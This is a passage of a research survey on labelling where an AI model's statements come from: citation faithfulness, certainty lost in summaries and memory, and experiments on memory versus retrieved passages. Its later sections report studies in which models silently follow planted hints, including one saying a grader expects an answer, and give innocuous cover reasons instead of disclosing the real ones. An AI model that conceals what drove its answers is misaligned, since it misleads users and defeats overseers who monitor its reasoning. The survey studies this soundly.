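Placeholders offer similar control over individual values. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the model receives a data table and writes a field's name wherever a value should appear.

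A program called a parser then reads this draft and replaces each field name with the value from the table. For a bridge database, the model might write "The bridge closed on" followed by the name of the closing-date field, and the parser would insert 3 March 2026. Readers can point at a value to see where it came from.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on summaries of basketball games. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 99% of the references pointed to the correct field. When software instead searched finished text for values that matched the table, it found the correct field only 35% to 46% of the time. The same number can occur in several fields, so recording the reference during writing is much more reliable than reconstructing it afterwards.

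In a test with 60 people, those links cut the average time to check a summary by 20%. People found errors equally often with and without the links but felt 5% more confident with them, so some of the added confidence was unjustified. The researchers had planted the errors by pointing a placeholder at a different value, so the test did not cover mistakes in the words around the values, which the links can't reveal. For example, the parser could insert the right date into a sentence that wrongly said the bridge had opened that day.

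None of these records can show how the model used its input. A log can prove that the notice was in the input when the model wrote the first sentence, but not that the model took the date from the notice. Placeholders and machine-copied quotations partly avoid this problem because the software itself takes the words or values from the source, but they don't show why the model selected those words or values.

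### How summaries change certainty

Even a complete record is of little use if the next system keeps the statement but drops the qualification. "It should reopen by summer" can easily become "It reopens by summer" in a summary, which presents a prediction as a fact.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased them, rewrote the findings as news or simplified the radiology sentences for patients. Another model then judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. Depending on the model and task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the outputs differed from the original in certainty. Most models increased certainty more often than they reduced it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often.

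These judgments are subjective, and the human annotators who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another. The judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical annotator did. People also strengthen claims when they write news. Human-written news versions of the findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases by the same measure, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models, although the human writers may have had more context and different aims.

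Repeated rewriting made the problem worse for the medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models were not consistently better. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported reduced the average for news from 64.3% to 41.9%. With these instructions, increases and decreases roughly balanced, but many individual sentences were still wrong.

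The researchers also tested whole documents, including summaries of 500 academic abstracts. In these tests, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they kept, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. This part of the study had less human validation.

The style of a hedge may affect whether compression removes it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, and formal ones became relatively more prominent.

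### How labels get lost in memory

The instructions for turning conversations into stored memories can encourage an assistant to drop qualifications. The default prompt in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) specifies "durable facts" written as short standalone statements. An alternative prompt also requires the model to keep words such as "probably" and "rumor" and never turn a tentative claim into a settled one.

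Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, cites earlier work in which 55% of memories based on conversational hearsay lost the claim's standing, meaning who said it and how sure they were. For business email, the figure was 7%. Kwon then tested whether the format of a note makes a difference, using 60 claims in two versions. A note about the footbridge would look like this:

- Bracketed aside: "The bridge reopens in June (per a neighbour; unconfirmed)."
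- Labelled fields: "The bridge reopens in June. SOURCE: a neighbour. CERTAINTY: unconfirmed."

A model compressed each version, along with the same seven unrelated notes, to a total of 25 or 12 words. A separate model run, which was not shown the original format, judged whether the claim appeared in the memory as fact, with a qualification or not at all. Kwon tested two Claude models, publicly registered a prediction, and then repeated the experiment on one of the models with 60 new claims.

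| Qualification survived | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Bracketed aside | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| Claims favouring fields / aside | 37 / 2 | 30 / 8 | 38 / 1 |

The advantage was about 15 percentage points each time. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped about half of the claims in both formats. Dropping a rumour is often less harmful than storing it as a fact, because the assistant can't later present it as true.

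In further tests, labels helped both models, but just making the note longer didn't help either. Full sentences such as "This came from a neighbour" helped Haiku but not Sonnet. The labelled format did poorly when sources disagreed, because it had only one field for the source. A note needs room for both sources if, for example, the council says June and the contractor says September.

The evidence is limited to two older models from one company, and Kwon wrote all the claims. The word limits were extreme, and the effect was small when the limits were looser. An earlier run with ten claims found a difference of only 3.7 points, which could have been chance. The registered repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation for the larger result, but it doesn't show how real memory systems would perform.

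Another advantage of labelled fields is that simple software can check them. If the original names a speaker, the source field must not be empty, and if the original is hedged, the certainty field must not read "asserted". Free text is harder to check because people can express doubt in many ways. *FACTWASH* (2026) compares each new memory with its source and flags missing attributions or stronger wording. If it can't match the two, it marks the memory "uncheckable". According to Kwon, such checks catch only about half of the lost hedges and attributions.

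A memory's citations can also leave out evidence that supports it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined memories whose citations were not enough to support them, and found the missing support elsewhere in the earlier conversation for nearly 60% of them. A system that had kept only the cited passages could not have recovered it. The wider history did not settle every case, because the models that checked the memories rejected unsupported ones inconsistently, and more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid ones.

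## Retrieved: what a citation says about where a claim came from

Suppose an assistant writes that Tanner's Reach footbridge closed on 3 March 2026 and links to the council's notice. A reader can take the link to mean both that the notice gives this date and that the assistant got the date from the notice. Anyone can check the first by opening the notice, but the second depends on what happened inside the model while it was writing, which the software's records don't show.

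### Support and origin

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model produces an answer from its weights and then attaches a passage that happens to match.

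In one example, someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model receives one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife.

| What the model does | What the reader sees | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the answer from the first document | Berlin, citing the first document | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls the answer, then finds a document that agrees | Berlin, citing the first document | Yes | No |
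| Recalls the answer, then finds a document containing the word | Berlin, citing the nightlife document | No | No |

The first two rows look identical to the reader, but only the first deserves the label "retrieved".

Some systems write the whole answer before searching for supporting pages. Wallat and colleagues count citations added this way as unfaithful by design. Models that write citations along with the text may cite faithfully, but nothing guarantees it.

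In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce, so a claim's origin matters even when the cited page supports it. That seems too strict for the footbridge, since the council's notice is good evidence for the closing date however the model arrived at it. Their argument is stronger for disputed claims. If a model answers from memory and then cites the one page in ten that agrees, the reader never learns about the other nine. Origin also matters when a source changes, because software then has to find the claims that came from it.

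### How often citations support the claims beside them

It is easier to measure whether a citation supports a claim than whether the claim came from it, and several teams have recently measured support in products people use. Amani and colleagues split answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into single claims and used a model to compare each claim with the text of the cited web pages. Only 30–46% of the claims were supported by the citation that immediately followed.

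Many of the other claims had support elsewhere, sometimes in another citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. The model may have taken these claims from the uncited pages. In conversations donated by users, Grok cited under 2% of the pages its searches returned, while DeepSeek cited 34%. Only 1–2% of citations linked to pages that do not exist.

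Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have similar problems. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and used a program to compare the cited statements with their pages. The program found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. It was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 11 points. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

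Other measurements of the same product are much more favourable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Agnoli and colleagues also mention an evaluation by the company Oumi, reported in the New York Times, which found support for 67%. They point out that Xu and colleagues used much simpler questions and a different model as the judge. In Agnoli and colleagues' own study, the support rate fell from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex.

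The studies also count different things. Amani and colleagues give a share of all claims, including those without a citation, while Agnoli and colleagues give a share of cited statements only. If their uncited factual statements and those with unreadable pages are added to the total, the corrected estimate falls to about 35% of factual statements, which is within the range that Amani and colleagues found for chat assistants. (Some of the unreadable pages may have supported their statements, so the true share could be higher.)

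Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Surprisingly, the scores for accuracy and completeness did not correlate with the share of supported statements. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Amani and colleagues found that claims with a supporting citation were more accurate on average than claims without any support, which seems to conflict with this result, but they rated single claims. The physicians' criteria applied to whole answers, which lost most of their accuracy points for omissions that a citation can't reveal.

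Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the answers may instead come mainly from the model's weights, with the citations added later. Their data can't confirm this, because they saw only the finished overviews. To find out where a claim came from, researchers have to change what the model reads and see whether its answer changes.

### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues first tested whether a few stray words could make a model cite a document. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that Cohere trained to answer from documents. After the model had answered a question with citations, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. Although the phrase alone gave no evidence for the claim, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen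 at random, and in 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

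This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. When Khan and Bhuyan tested the same passages without the added words, the model never cited any that the first answer had not cited, so the added words caused the whole effect.

The check changed how to read the results for passages that the answer already cited for another statement. On one set of questions, the model cited all 69 such passages without the added words and 58 with them, so the 58 citations are not evidence that the added words led the model to cite a passage. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for this kind of passage but made no such comparison, so their figure is hard to interpret.

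Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for final answers that matched a reference. Two cited the altered passages about as often as the original model, and the third cited them slightly more often. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

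van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the internal signals at particular points from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket.

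They found that early parts of the network matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. Copying the signal at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could switch the citation on or off, even though the question was identical in both. The signal at the answer itself was not among the most decisive. They conclude that a shallow process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, can determine whether the model cites. This would explain why four words were enough to move a citation. But they studied one small model with one document at a time and didn't trace how it produced its answers, so they couldn't show how separate the two processes are.

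None of this shows that the answers came from memory. The Qwen model may well have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. Planting words tests how a model chooses its citation, but finding where the claim came from requires a different experiment.

### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas and colleagues designed such an experiment. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question using five retrieved passages and adds citations.
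2. Software finds a number, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. It replaces this number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
4. The model answers the same question again with the altered passages.
5. If the false number appears in the new answer, the model took it from the passages. If the original number returns, it came from the model's weights, because it is no longer anywhere in the input. If neither appears, the researchers discard the case.

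For example, researchers changed the passages to date the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967", which is wrong but faithfully cited. When they changed the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the true year, 1037, and cited two passages that no longer contained it.

They ran the test on six open models, with 800 questions for each.

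| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of these claims, about as often as for claims from the passages, so a citation didn't show where the number came from. The two smallest models often omitted citations.

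Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, perhaps because they had memorized more. Size is not the only influence, since Llama-3.1-8B relied on it almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved a date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
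| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is sensible for a model to reject a 19th-century iPhone, so the higher rates partly measure how well models detect implausible dates. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the smallest change as the closest to a test of where a claim came from. Adding four sample answers to the prompt also raised the share of claims for which Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory from 5.4% to 12.6%.

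In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered value but questioned it. For example, when the altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The researchers counted these claims as coming from the passages because the model reported the altered value. Excluding these claims would make the model's memory rate 20.0%.

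An earlier version of the experiment wrongly counted some answers as coming from memory. The software had changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting the error reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Three people then judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 82.8% of cases. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the altered passage but objected to it, which the judges tended to classify as memory.

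Even a perfect label would describe only the second answer. In the first, the passages and the model's memory usually agreed, so either could have supplied the year. The test would undercount memory if the model recalls a year when nothing contradicts it but defers to the passages when they differ. It would overcount memory if the model first took the year from a passage and then rejected the altered version as implausible.

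The results come mostly from one set of factual questions with answers that contain a number. On two other sets, only 16.5% and 21.8% of the answers contained a suitable number, and the researchers found just seven memory claims in total. They did not test a frontier model. Someone could run the experiment on a leading assistant, since it only requires supplying passages and reading the answer. But the detection methods require the model's word probabilities, which the companies behind closed frontier models do not provide.

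*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from larger models. It covers 13 models, including GPT-5, though not the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers asked a question with a numerical answer, then told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it. How far the models moved towards that figure barely depended on the site's reliability. The site's popularity had about twice as much influence, but this was also weak. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth but no better at favouring reliable sites. The experiment involved no retrieved pages or citations, but it suggests that a model's abandoning its memory for a source is little evidence of the source's quality.

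### Detecting claims from memory

Altering the passages and asking again is too slow for everyday use, so a way to detect claims from memory in a single answer would help. One candidate is a support checker, a model that developers already use to test whether a cited passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues scored detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The support checker averaged 0.51 across the six models.

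They attribute this to how models choose citations. A model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the checker finds support just as it would if the model had taken the answer from the passage.

That is a convincing reason to expect failure in ordinary use, but it doesn't fully explain the score. In the experiment, the passages no longer agreed with the memory claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the 35 claims from memory and 96.5% of the claims from the cited passage, so a simple text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker missed the changed numbers and gave the memory claims slightly higher support scores on average. Three other checkers also performed close to chance. A better checker might do well in the experiment and still be useless on an ordinary answer, where the page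 and the model's memory give the same year.

The model's word probabilities were more informative. Software can run the model over the same answer with and without the passages and compare the probabilities at the disputed number. If "1037" is already highly probable without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests the number came from memory. If no number is highly probable without the passages but one is with them, that number probably came from the passages. This comparison reached an average AUROC of 0.79, or 0.77 without the smallest model, which had only six memory claims.

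The comparison has to focus on the number itself. Averaging over the whole sentence reduced the score to between 0.67 and 0.70, because most of the words have nothing to do with the disputed fact. Using only the probabilities with the passages present was no better than chance, because the model then assigns the number a high probability wherever it came from.

In the experiment, the researchers also knew which number to examine. A real detector would have to try every number in the answer, and doing so reduced the score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

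A more basic problem is that the method detects whether the model could have answered from memory, which doesn't always mean that it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it used its memory for only 29 of them and followed the altered passages for the other 191. Among the 205 claims where it could not produce the number, 6 came from memory. The model was thus more than four times as likely to rely on memory when it could produce the number without passages, but a warning on every such claim would still have been wrong 87% of the time.

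### When a warning is worth showing

An assistant could use this method to add a warning such as "possibly from memory" to suspicious citations. Some of these warnings would wrongly cast doubt on faithful citations. Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on their precision, the share that are right, and on how harmful a false warning is compared with missing an unfaithful citation.

Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed memory claim cost c. If the precision is p, then out of every 100 warnings, 100p are right, and each of these avoids a cost of c. The other 100(1 − p) are wrong, and each costs 1. The average gain per warning is

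pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1.

This is positive only when p is greater than 1/(1 + c). Abbas and colleagues judge their detector by this rule. The best precision they found for any model, at any number of warnings, was 0.45.

| Cost of a missed claim (c) | Precision needed | Result of 100 warnings at precision 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 0.50 | 45 − 55 = −10 |
| 3 | More than 0.25 | 3 × 45 − 55 = +80 |

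If the two errors are equally bad, the warnings do more harm than good on all six models. If a missed claim is three times as bad, they can help. At that ratio, the best possible number of warnings reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reduce it for the other three models. The table uses these best settings, which the researchers found after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose a setting in advance would probably do worse.

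Precision is low partly because few claims come from memory. If 8% do, random warnings are right 8% of the time, and even a fairly good detector has to find those claims among a much larger number of faithful ones.

The right value for c depends on what the reader needs to know. A missed memory claim does almost no harm to a resident who wants to know whether the footbridge is closed and has a notice that confirms it. But if a lawyer needs to know which judgment an argument rests on, a missed claim might do far more harm than a needless check. Abbas and colleagues argue that a missed claim is generally worse than a false warning, because a false warning only leads the reader to check a sound citation.

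An assistant could avoid the problem by claiming less. A label such as "this page supports the statement" doesn't indicate where the statement came from, but software can test whether the label is accurate. The assistant could reserve "taken from this page" for quotations and values that its software copied directly from the source.

### Training models to depend on the passages

Another approach is to train a model that has little to recall. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with codes such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same code throughout a document but could have a different one in the next. The model could therefore learn how sentences and arguments work without learning facts about particular people or places.

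When someone asks a question, software replaces the names in the question and the supplied passages in the same way. The model answers using the codes, and the software restores the names. For the footbridge, the model would receive a code instead of "Tanner's Reach", so it could not recall that the bridge dates from 1932. It could still find the closing date in the notice, because the notice would use the same code.

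The researchers trained pairs of models that were identical except for the replaced names. Without supplied passages, the models trained on codes could recall almost no facts. With passages that a search had retrieved from Wikipedia, they did better than the ordinary models:

| Test | Score, ordinary model | Score, trained on codes | Declined to answer, ordinary | Declined, trained on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
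| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |

The models trained on codes also declined to answer more often, which is desirable when the passages lack the answer. They did better than models trained on text with random words hidden or names shuffled, so disrupting the training text does not alone explain the benefit.

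The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion word pieces of training text, and the researchers trained them further for each test. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a commercial assistant. An assistant built this way would also lose much of what people use assistants for, since most ChatGPT answers come without a search. A company could keep an ordinary model for those answers and use this kind only when it has documents to work from.

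The training also wouldn't guarantee that every statement came from a passage. The software missed 10–13% of the names and, by design, left numbers and dates in place. Facts that don't involve a name, such as the boiling point of water, could also remain in the weights. The researchers tested whether the answers were right, but not whether the citations were faithful. A model that can't recall who played the Joker has to find the name in a passage, but it could still cite the wrong passage.

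## Inferred: whether a model can report its own reasoning steps

An "inferred" label means that the model used the premises listed in the label, and that a step of reasoning or calculation leads from them to the statement. A statement can meet one condition without the other. When giving the age of a bridge, a model may subtract 1932 from 2026 and wrongly get 84, or it may recall the age and then write out a correct subtraction that it never used.

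### Four hard cases

It is better to label a paraphrase "retrieved" as long as it adds nothing to its source. A paraphrase does follow from its source, but if every rewording counted as an inference, almost every sentence based on a document would be labelled "inferred". If the council's notice gives "inspection" as the reason for closing the footbridge, "shut for checks" is a paraphrase, but "shut because it is unsafe" is a conclusion because it adds a claim that isn't in the notice.

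A sum is an inference, even when the arithmetic is certain. Suppose the notice lists repairs of £40,000, £25,000 and £10,000. "The listed repairs come to £75,000" rests on three premises, all in the notice, while "The repairs will cost £75,000" also requires the premise that the list is complete.

Claims in a summary of ten documents can rest on different grounds. If seven of ten letters to the council oppose the closure, that count is an inference from all ten, and a label citing only the seven would leave out the other three. Concluding that most residents oppose the closure also requires assuming that the letter writers are typical.

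The hardest case is a conclusion that the model also remembers from training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of its network from more interpretable parts and traced which parts contributed to an answer. They checked the result by suppressing or swapping signals in the original network.

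When the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the signal for Texas with the one for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the two-step pathway contributed to the answer. "Inferred" would be correct, but "recalled" would be partly correct too, and a system that allows one label per sentence would have to omit one of them.

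### Training a model to name its premises

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to attach similar labels as it writes. After each factual sentence, the model adds a tag that lists the supporting source sentences by number and gives each one a relation:

- Quotation: the answer copies some or all of the source's wording, with at most small changes.
- Compression: the answer condenses longer or scattered material and keeps the key information.
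- Inference: the answer draws a conclusion that the sources support but do not state.

Only some of the hard cases fit clearly into one of these relations. The sum would be an inference. A loose paraphrase of one sentence is not a quotation, so it would have to count as compression even if it is no shorter. A summary of ten documents could be compression or inference, because the annotation rules count combining facts across documents as inference. A remembered conclusion fits none of the relations, because the model must base every factual sentence on the documents.

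The training data, called ReFInE, came from an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed a tag for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected faulty ones. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences supported the answer and whether the relation was right. The dataset has 12,540 examples for imitation, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing.

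Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate the tagged answers. The model then wrote several answers to each question, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to favour those with a higher reward. The reward combined a score for how closely the wording matched the reference answer with a score for how well the tags matched.

The tag score is an F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's entries that are right) and recall R (the share of the reference's entries that the model found):

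F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference tag for a bridge's age lists one sentence from the notice and one from a local history, and labels both as inference. If the model lists the same two sentences but labels one as compression, only one entry matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

The table gives the average F1 as a percentage. A language model also graded the tags for each relation on a scale from 0 to 5.

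| Model | F1 of tags | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

All four models did far better at quotation than at inference. The grader penalised answers that left out a relation the reference used, so the very low inference scores may be partly due to models rarely choosing that label. GenProve was trained on this labelling scheme, while the other models had only instructions and an example. GenProve's F1 was 92.4 when only the choice of document counted, so its main difficulty was picking the exact sentences and relations.

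Rewarding the tags alone raised their F1 to 60.3, but the answers got worse and the overall grade fell from 3.14 to 2.71.

Even perfect scores would not show that the model had reasoned from the cited sentences. GPT-4o tagged reference answers that already existed, and the experts checked whether the sources supported each answer, not how anyone had arrived at it. GenProve's "inference" therefore means that a statement can be inferred from the sources, whether or not the model did so.

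### Reasoning written before the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought seems to provide the missing record. Researchers test it by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

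*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a widely cited version of this experiment, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests the likely reasons are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new judge defined acknowledgment more broadly.

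The counting method makes a large difference. Young used two methods on the same cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software accepted any matching keyword, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Reasoning depended on the hint, per Claude | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
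| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases it did not give his opinion as a reason for the answer. To justify an inference label, the reasoning must state that the answer depends on a premise, not just mention the premise.

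Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about a third, and in neither in 11.8%.

Hints that state the answer are easy to follow without any written working. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) compared these simple hints with ones that a model had to decode, for instance by arithmetic. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could normally answer. All eleven chose a wrong option more often when a simple hint pointed to it than when they had no hint. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints at a rate 38 percentage points above its no-hint baseline,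 the largest gap of any model.

With the harder hints, silent following fell close to the baseline for most models, and to 5 points above it for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but it almost always disclosed this in its reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so those written steps are likely to be part of the real computation. This may explain the drop, but the experiment can't rule out that models tended to avoid using hints they had to reason about openly.

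The limit also varies between models. Most of them needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. A more capable model can therefore solve a problem without writing out the steps that a weaker one needs to write. More encouragingly, the models often wrote out how they decoded a hint even when they could have decoded it without writing.

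An assistant often gets its premises from tools, and premises from that source may be less likely to appear in its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's views, either in the user's message or, in the same words, as a tool result. Some versions summarised the user's views, and others supplied emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

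For all 15 models, when the answer matched the user's views, the reasoning less often recorded a decision to tailor it if the evidence of those views came from a tool rather than the user's message. The reasoning also recorded this decision less often if the model had to infer the views. The researchers then told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, which is close to asking for inference labels. The gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because more answers followed views in the user's message with no record of that decision in the reasoning. Tailoring an answer to someone's opinions differs from drawing a factual conclusion, so the result may not fully apply to factual inferences, but it suggests that an instruction alone won't produce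 reliable labels.

### Explanations given afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The pathways they found inside the model worked differently. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

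Tracing these pathways gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of the computation, so the model may also have done calculations that the method missed. Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these representations.

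A model's wrong explanation of its reasoning is more serious when it conceals a bad reason than when it misdescribes mental arithmetic that gave the right answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason for leaving out an expected name, such as Einstein, into the model's reasoning and later asked the model why the name was missing.

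| Model | Lists that kept the name, plausible reason | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without the inserted text, over 99% of the lists included the name. One plausible reason in the inserted text was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and one extreme reason was hatred of humans. The models often gave acceptable reasons, such as wanting a range of fields, instead of disclosing the inserted ones. The reported sample sizes suggest that the researchers asked the question even when the name was still on the list. If so, the disclosure rates are too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons.

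### The argument against inference labels

These findings support an argument that inference labels are unreliable:

1. An inference label asserts that the model reached a statement from the premises it names.
2. Software logs don't record how a model used its input, so the label depends on the model's own account.
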